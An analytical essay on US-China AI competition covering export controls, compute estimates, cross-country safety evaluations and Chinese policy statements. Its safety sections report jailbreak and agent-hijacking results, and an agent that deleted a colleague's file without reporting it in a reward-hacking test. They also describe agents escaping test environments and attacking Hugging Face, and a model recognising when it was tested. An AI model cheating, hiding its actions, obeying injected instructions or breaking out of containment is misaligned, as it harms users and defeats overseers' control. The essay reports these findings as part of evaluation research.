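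Performing 10^26 operations does not take an enormous number of chips. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its maximum speed. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, one chip does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run takes roughly 32,000 chips for three months. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the same generation by January 2025, though some were probably weaker versions. The diverted Supermicro servers could have done the same run in about seven weeks.

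So even strict limits on chips are unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from training a model the size of most of this year's Claudes, if it has the know-how. The largest American models may be out of reach. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Mythos and Fable may have used more.

Working out how to build a model takes more resources than building it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. His two claims are consistent if a company uses most of its chips to find methods and serve customers, and a fairly small share for the final training run. Chip limits would then do little to stop a follower from reproducing a model whose methods it knows, but they would slow its development of new methods.

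The controls therefore depend on secrecy more than their supporters usually admit. If American methods stay secret, a Chinese company has to repeat the experiments with a fraction of the chips. If the methods leak within three months, it needs only enough chips for a few tests and one training run, and the controls mainly limit how many people can use the result. Triolo cites Bostrom's old judgement that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from controlling most of the world's computing power.

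One finding about algorithms supports the other side. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives estimates for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the design it replaced would have needed six times as much compute to match it. At 10^17 operations the figure was 28 times, and an extrapolation to the scale at which the Transformer was introduced in 2017 gives 91 times. A developer that can run only small tests may therefore reject a method that would have worked at large scale. This is less of a problem for a follower, which can often see from the leader's products which methods justify a large test.

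The algorithms' contribution is difficult to check because Anthropic has not published detailed figures on what each new method added, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish still concludes that regulation of large developers' models should start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's AI safety law. He also wants governments to look at what models can do as well as how much compute went into them. The same reasoning applies to a government that judges Chinese progress by counting chips.

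### Time, width and cooperation

Export controls can gain the US time without widening its lead. If Chinese models would have caught up by now without the controls, a constant gap of six or seven months is a success. Chip shortages, delays and companies' efforts to get around the rules all suggest that the controls have gained the US some time, though nobody knows how many months.

There is less evidence that export controls have widened the lead. The measured gap did not grow between 2023 and mid-2026, and the forecasts that it will grow depend on a rule from November. The first half of 2027 will be a fair test of that rule. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 arrive by March and are within six months of the American frontier, the rule will have done little. If neither appears until summer and both are a year behind, the case for the controls will be much stronger, although better defences against distillation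 would explain part of the lag.

The harm to cooperation is real but hard to measure. Triolo predicted in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking progress on safety with China, yet the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026 with most of the controls in place. The agreement counts against his strongest claim but does not show that the controls are harmless, since the two countries might have agreed on more without them. According to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026), the accusations against Moonshot had already put cooperation at risk that summer. Anthropic, by contrast, expects Beijing to be more willing to talk when it is far behind.

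### Two years or ten

The case for the controls is strongest if AI's main effects arrive within about two years. Huawei cannot close the production gap by then, and the long-run drawback of pushing China towards its own chips would come too late to matter much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

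On Greenblatt's formula, a six-month lead would grow to about 20 months in two years if the United States kept a sevenfold advantage in compute and no methods leaked. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. If leaks cancelled half of that growth, the lead would be about 13 months. Both figures are optimistic, because leaks appear to have cancelled nearly all of the growth so far. A short timeline makes Triolo's warning about war more pressing.

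Over ten years the case is much weaker. To go from 2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2027 to parity in 2036, Huawei would have to grow its output about 54 per cent a year faster than Nvidia, which is a lot to expect. But it would need to grow only about 20 per cent a year faster to reach a tenth of Nvidia's output, and that might be enough. Triolo notes that some supporters of the controls now say a clear advantage could take a decade to appear, which he finds hard to reconcile with how much China's chip industry could improve in that time.

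Better algorithms will also make any fixed limit less effective. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. A Chinese company that knew the methods could then train such a model in three or four months on 760 rented H200s, the number the November rule allows without a licence. Commerce would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually be trying to control ordinary business computing. Chips would still determine how widely China could use AI in its factories, offices and armed forces. Over a decade, that may matter more than which country trained the best model.

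## Safety tests and conduct, compared by country

A longer American lead matters to people outside the United States mainly if American AI is safer than Chinese AI, or if Washington is less likely than Beijing to use AI for repression. Anthropic makes both claims. It argues that the political system where companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and so help determine whether it is safe and whose security it protects. The safety claim is easier to check, because testers can ask models from both countries the same questions.

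### Evidence that American models are safer

The best-known figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The American models answered 8 per cent. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on frontier American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

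Chinese companies also publish less about safety. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none of those results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model.

Newer tests show the same pattern. Anthropic cites an April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to such weapons far less often than frontier American models did. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, while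 Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

These weaknesses are more serious in open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot put them back. If Chinese companies led and kept publishing their weights, the most capable models in the world would be available without safeguards from the day of release, and defenders would lose the months they now have to prepare. This is the best safety argument for an American lead, but it applies to open-weight models from any country, and the White House wants American companies to publish leading ones too.

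### Chinese safety practice

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable than its DeepSeek study. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against a program that searched for new attacks, but not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The tests differ from those of 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a Chinese developer had clearly become better at making models that resist jailbreaks.

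*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, follows families of models over a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier early on and then improved on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The families that got sharply worse were Grok, from the American company xAI, on loss of control, and Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, on biology.

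Chinese researchers are also studying the risks that worry American safety researchers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers whether models try to escape and copy themselves, and how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. It also proposes ways to reduce these risks. The laboratory's work shows that Chinese institutions have the skills to run such tests, but it does not make up for the companies' silence about their own products.

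Chinese law also requires some testing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent on test questions that a model should refuse. But most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination and the rights of individuals and businesses, so a model could pass that test and still help someone build a cyberattack.

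### Differences between American developers

In one safety test, American models differed from each other about as much as they did from a Chinese model. In early 2025 the network company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on several AI models, using 50 harmful prompts. SecurityWeek reported that it worked every time on DeepSeek's R1, 26 per cent of the time on OpenAI's o1, and between 36 and 96 per cent of the time on the other models, which were also American.

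The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times.

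| Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Open-weight developers | four models, 16.6% to 44.1% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the open-weight developers. The Chinese models in the test therefore cheated more than the best American models and less than the worst two. The gap between Google's best and worst models was larger than the gap between the best American model and the worst open-weight one.

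The ranking changes when Gray Swan tests for hijacking. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An American open-weight model was thus easier to hijack than a Chinese one. Google had some of the models most resistant to hijacking and also the model that cheated most, so a developer can do well on one kind of safety test and badly on another.

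The most serious known incident of 2026 involved an American company, OpenAI. In July, its agents broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could have been catastrophic. He says similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

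In August, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet the same month, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on the House Select Committee on China. The researcher who reported it thought Kimi K3 had no guardrails to prevent it from cheating. Developers in both the US and China have therefore built agents that have gone beyond the limits of their tests.

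### What the tests cannot separate

The comparisons between countries have a serious flaw, which CAISI acknowledges. When it tested safeguards, the American models had all their usual protections, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without added protections, because customers who download them would probably use them that way. The results are a fair comparison of what a criminal could get hold of, but a poor measure of how carefully American and Chinese companies train their models, because classifiers account for part of the difference.

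How a tester words a request also affects whether a model refuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that asked it to build a working attack without saying why. SaferAI used similar tasks, which is probably why it found no refusals. Refusing more often also has a drawback, because a model that won't complete a cyber test may be just as unhelpful to a security engineer who wants to check a company's defences.

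Safety scores can also change without any change to the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that scores on its test changed from day to day, which suggests that companies keep adjusting the protections around their models. When Anzen Research ran Kimi K3 in two hosting set-ups, the amount of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold. Kimi K3 also nearly always recognised that it was being tested, so it could behave better or worse with ordinary users.

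Measurements of cheating have a similar problem. UK AISI uses one AI model to flag rule-breaking in everything another model did. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimum estimates. Small differences between models also mean little. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A model would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to arise this way.

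The testers are not neutral either. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private tests to AI developers. When CAISI published its DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed it up as "American AI dominates". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do.

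CAISI's work has since become less stable. Khanna writes that one head of CAISI was out after four days in April 2026 and that the next resigned in July. He cites reports that officials had blocked some of its assessments and that it had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Its 2025 study found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Without newer results, it is unclear whether that gap has closed.

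The evidence is also biased in the other direction. According to Just Security, the British institute's publications covered only American systems until 2026, so outsiders know more about how American models misbehave than Chinese ones. American developers also appear to publish more about their own failures. So three reported American incidents and one Chinese one do not show that American agents are worse.

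### Surveillance and weapons

The evidence on political use favours the United States more clearly. Anthropic writes that Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Independent evidence supports this. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a Xinjiang police app and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door. That system was much simpler than today's AI. Authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of people willing to enforce it, and Anthropic fears that better models would remove that limit.

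The evidence about exports is weaker. Anthropic argues that Chinese surveillance technology has helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with technology from American ones. He found that advanced democracies were more likely to use AI surveillance than closed autocracies, but his count doesn't show how countries used it. In ChinAI, Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese infrastructure would increase digital repression by governments that had not already embraced authoritarianism. They compare the fear to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy. Their point is reasonable, but a government that already wants to monitor its opponents could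 do so more cheaply with better tools.

The American case is a dispute over how the government might use AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one.

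According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows that the government would not promise a supplier that it wouldn't use AI to watch Americans, and that the courts did not treat that refusal as a reason to strike down the designation. It does not show that the Pentagon has used AI this way. Anthropic is a party to the case, so its account of the negotiations is not neutral, but nobody seems to dispute which restrictions it wanted.

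People who want the United States to lead reply that courts, elections and a free press make the two countries very different. The case supports them. An American company sued its own government, won in one court, lost narrowly in another and can still appeal. Newspapers covered the argument, and an opposition politician could demand public answers from the commerce secretary about CAISI. By contrast, Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer police software from outside China to learn how the police in Xinjiang worked. Americans can also vote out a government that abuses AI.

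This reply is convincing about the two political systems, but judges often defer to governments on national security, and a remedy that takes a year may come several generations of AI too late. American elections and constitutional rights give people abroad much less protection, and even Anthropic's proposed limit on surveillance covered only Americans. Someone in a third country has better reasons to prefer American leadership if American companies and courts restrict what Washington can do abroad.

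Beijing may be able to access its companies' models more directly than Washington can. Ding sees "some validity" in Anthropic's warning that Beijing would have had first use of Mythos Preview if a Chinese company had built it, because a Chinese regulation on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige the developer to share what the model found. But he quotes a study according to which it is unclear whom the regulation covers and doubtful that the ministry could handle all the reports. The Pentagon's designation put pressure on a company over the terms of a sale, but the company could still refuse to sell.

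### What leaders have done with their leads

Even if American institutions are better, a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time for safety. Anthropic argues that close competition pushes companies to release products before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but the lead in the model is the gap between the top two teams, and in 2026 both were American. Anthropic launched Fable 5 30 days before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, when the best Chinese models were about five months behind. Gray Swan's newest reports cover five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November. An American company that spends two extra months on safety tests risks losing customers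 to another American company long before China catches up.

The period after late 2022 is a useful test of whether a lead makes companies more careful, because the American lead over China may then have been three years or more. OpenAI used its lead well with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023 after what it described as six months of work on making it safer. But in February 2023 its partner Microsoft had already put an early version into the Bing search engine, where it insulted and threatened some users. Google then hurried out its own chatbot. The companies were worried about competition from each other, and the lead over China did not slow them down.

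The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a lead resulting in caution, because it gave Anthropic's partners time to repair their software. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two cyber tests, and by July CAISI counted it among publicly released models. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, whose general ability on Epoch AI's scale was about the same as Mythos Preview's, so defenders had exclusive use of that level of ability for roughly two months.

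The developers with the strongest models seem to be the most careful, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test. This may be because leading lets developers do more safety work, or more simply because these two companies had more money and more safety researchers from the start. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so greater capability does not by itself make models safer.

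Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that the companies have not used their lead enough. He thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. The current lead over China is too short to provide that much time. If the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 12 months, and the American companies are then only six months behind where they would otherwise have been. However the leader slows down, a six-month lead allows at most six months of extra safety work, unless slower American progress also slows China. That could happen, since Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, but a delay of one or two years would probably need an agreement between the two governments.

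### How much nationality explains

Gray Swan's cheating results allow a rough estimate of how strongly a model's nationality is related to its score. The ten American closed models with known scores average about 18 per cent, and at most three of the four open-weight models are Chinese. Nationality would account for about 7 per cent of the variance among these 13 models if those three scored in the middle of the open-weight range, and about 27 per cent if all three had the worst open-weight score. This is one test of a small group of models, and the true share could be lower still, because part of the difference probably comes from the Chinese models being open-weight.

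Nationality matters more for misuse. Chinese models have been easier to jailbreak and more likely to answer dangerous questions about biology, though CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the jailbreaking gap is shrinking. How a company releases its model probably matters at least as much, since an American open-weight model would have the same basic weakness as a Chinese one.

The countries differ most clearly in what citizens can do when their government misuses AI. An American lead protects that difference only if Americans keep the institutions behind it working, and the Pentagon case is an early test of those institutions. When judging a model's safety, the evidence supports asking who developed it and how they released it before asking which country it came from.

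## Official statements, surveys and the alternatives to two blocs

The claim that the United States must beat China to superintelligence assumes that China is trying to build it. Researchers who study Chinese policy disagree about whether it is, and some think Americans invented most of the contest.

### Where the race story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He accepts that the two countries compete. But he thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, according to an extract in Amadori and colleagues.

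Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, tells the history. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. The same year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed the Pentagon to spend more because of China, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 an American official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI to Congress.

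The history shows who gained from the story, but people who profit from a claim are sometimes right. The history also begins with a real Chinese plan to lead the world in AI, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger about superintelligence than about AI in general. His case depends on what Beijing has published and funded.

### What Beijing has published

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, days after the American plan. Comparing the two for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Hine finds the Chinese plan less specific. It calls for helping developing countries to design and govern AI, building global rules through the United Nations and pursuing innovation together. Hine thinks this language reflects both real belief and diplomacy. Because the plan was written for foreign governments, it is weak evidence of what China intends to do at home.

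China's domestic documents are more useful. The State Council's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI in only half a sentence, an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

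AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, most of them about using it. The newsletter points out that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that "explore" implies no deadline. The plan also calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to manage AI risks, but the only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

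MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures", while Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions can be fair, because the promise covers several technologies, including quantum computing, and what the plan says about AI is mostly about industry.

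Articles written for Party officials are more openly competitive. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by staff of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, and a state research institute, places China in the "first tier" of AI development. In *Qiushi*'s May 2026 issue, Yu Xiaohui, then head of a government research academy, wrote about "winning strategic initiative" and claimed that leading Chinese companies can often match or overtake their rivals on key technologies within one or two model generations. But he said the "commanding heights" the Party wanted to seize were in industrial applications.

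The following month the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* carried an essay that acknowledged China still depended on others for high-end training chips and said it had to move from following to leading. The essay also described AI as a tool without consciousness or moral responsibility. So China does want to lead, but these documents define leadership mainly by how well the economy uses AI and how little it depends on foreign suppliers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reaches a similar view and also lists state control among Beijing's priorities.

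### Evidence that China is racing

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that such aims fit the way the Party organises research. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects firms like Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products.

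Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that competes mainly on efficiency, adoption and robots. They look less exceptional now. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to catch up on self-improving AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

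China's AI spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, or roughly 4 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on AI in 2026. Other Chinese banks, local governments and companies are spending too, so the comparison understates the Chinese total. But the bank's money is for the whole industry, from chips to factory software, so it is poor evidence of a crash programme. Transformer also finds no sign that Beijing has pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

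The official language changed most in late 2026. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) had reprinted an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the words "better slow than sorry", but a scientist's warning did not commit the Party to anything. On 16 November the Party's own journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

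Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others take it as only the journal's view, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article calls for global rules and blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for the lack of them, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. Two weeks later *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, described safety and control as an increasingly important precondition for developing AI well.

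So the claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent may be out of date. Their main conclusion, that there is no public evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first, still looks right. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, but some signs of one would be hard to hide. Chinese companies would probably stop publishing their best models and would lose chips to the state. Some companies have started to restrict access, but Z.ai and Moonshot were still publishing weights this summer.

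Some of the American arguments also depend less on Beijing's intentions than they seem to. A country six months behind could build superintelligence six months after the United States without ever deciding to race. The evidence about Beijing's intentions does, however, weaken the argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China. A government that starts to take an intelligence explosion seriously has new reasons both to cooperate and to race, so the November article in *Qiushi* could be an early sign of either.

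### Race language against regulation

American companies have often cited competition with China to oppose regulation at home. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill, which the governor later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the American action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, to support proposals ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

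President Trump makes the argument most bluntly. In September 2026 he compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress. He also refused to work with Beijing on the technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

A more careful version of the case against regulation is that a company following fifty different state laws spends time and money that a Chinese rival does not. On this argument, rules that bind only American developers could also leave the world with the same dangerous systems and move the lead to a worse government. Vice President Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance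 and propaganda.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed makes a country safer overall, and he rejects all three. To show that leads don't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. The lag in months is better evidence, because a percentage gap reveals little about time, and it supports him, having stayed well under a year. To argue that rules don't slow developers much, he relies heavily on environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. That comparison may not hold, because AI companies release products much faster than carmakers do.

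How much a rule reduces the US lead depends on what it slows down. If a law makes every company test a new model for a month before release while its researchers carry on with the next one, every release comes a month later, so a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If a law instead slows research by 10 per cent and China keeps its pace, the United States loses 1.2 months every year, and the whole six-month lead in five years. The race argument is therefore much stronger against limits on electricity, chips and training data than against safety tests, although companies have used it against both.

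Race language also affects the debate over AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### What the public and experts think

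Surveys seldom ask people to choose between leading China in AI and making AI safer, so they give only indirect evidence of public opinion on the race. The AP-NORC Center, which polls Americans for the Associated Press, found in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but someone could think that and still not want the United States to slow down alone. A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that campaigns for American technological leadership, came closer to that question by asking people to choose between speed and rules.

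| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2024 | about 23,700 adults in 32 countries | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | China 83% yes, United States 39% |
| Gallup, 2025 | about 3,100 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% as fast as possible |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | most say yes |
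| Grace and others, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | median 28 years for those educated in China, 76 for those educated in the US |
| Grace and others, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When is there an even chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks? | 2047 |

The Chinese enthusiasm is probably real but overstated. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. More surprisingly, researchers educated in China said in 2016 that they expected human-level AI much sooner than those educated in the United States did. If Beijing has been slower than Washington to talk about AGI, a lack of Chinese experts who believed in it may not be the reason. But that result is ten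 years old and rests on a small number of people in each country.

Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Neither survey asked whether it mattered which country built such a system.

### Are there only two sides?

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 drew criticism from both the United States and China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, attributed the paper to commercial worry, since Anthropic charges dozens of times more than DeepSeek for the same amount of text. The article advised the company to cut its prices but did not answer the claims about smuggled chips. Smuggling would be a problem whatever Anthropic's motives were.

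In his ChinAI reply, Ding calls the two scenarios a false dichotomy and doubts that any AI system is entirely American or entirely Chinese. The American search company Perplexity, for example, let subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship. Chinese developers also train on American chips. A customer in Brazil may therefore use a Chinese model on American hardware through a local company, which makes it hard to assign that customer to either bloc.

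Defenders of the two-bloc view can accept all of this and reply that only American and Chinese companies build frontier models. The November article in *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures that also show AI concentrated in a few rich countries, which have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture investment in AI. The defenders' reply describes the present well, but it is less clear that other countries are incapable of building such models.

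One data centre could be enough for the final training run. The Chinese writer Zhou Li describes a site that the Dutch company Nebius is building in Finland, with room for 60,000 graphics processors. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H200, they could train a model the size of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in about seven weeks. Europe lacks the experience to know what to train and the spare chips to run thousands of experiments. Its planned €20 billion fund for large AI data centres is about a thirtieth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. Even hosting American projects has proved difficult for other countries. OpenAI paused one in north-east England in April 2026, largely because industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in America.

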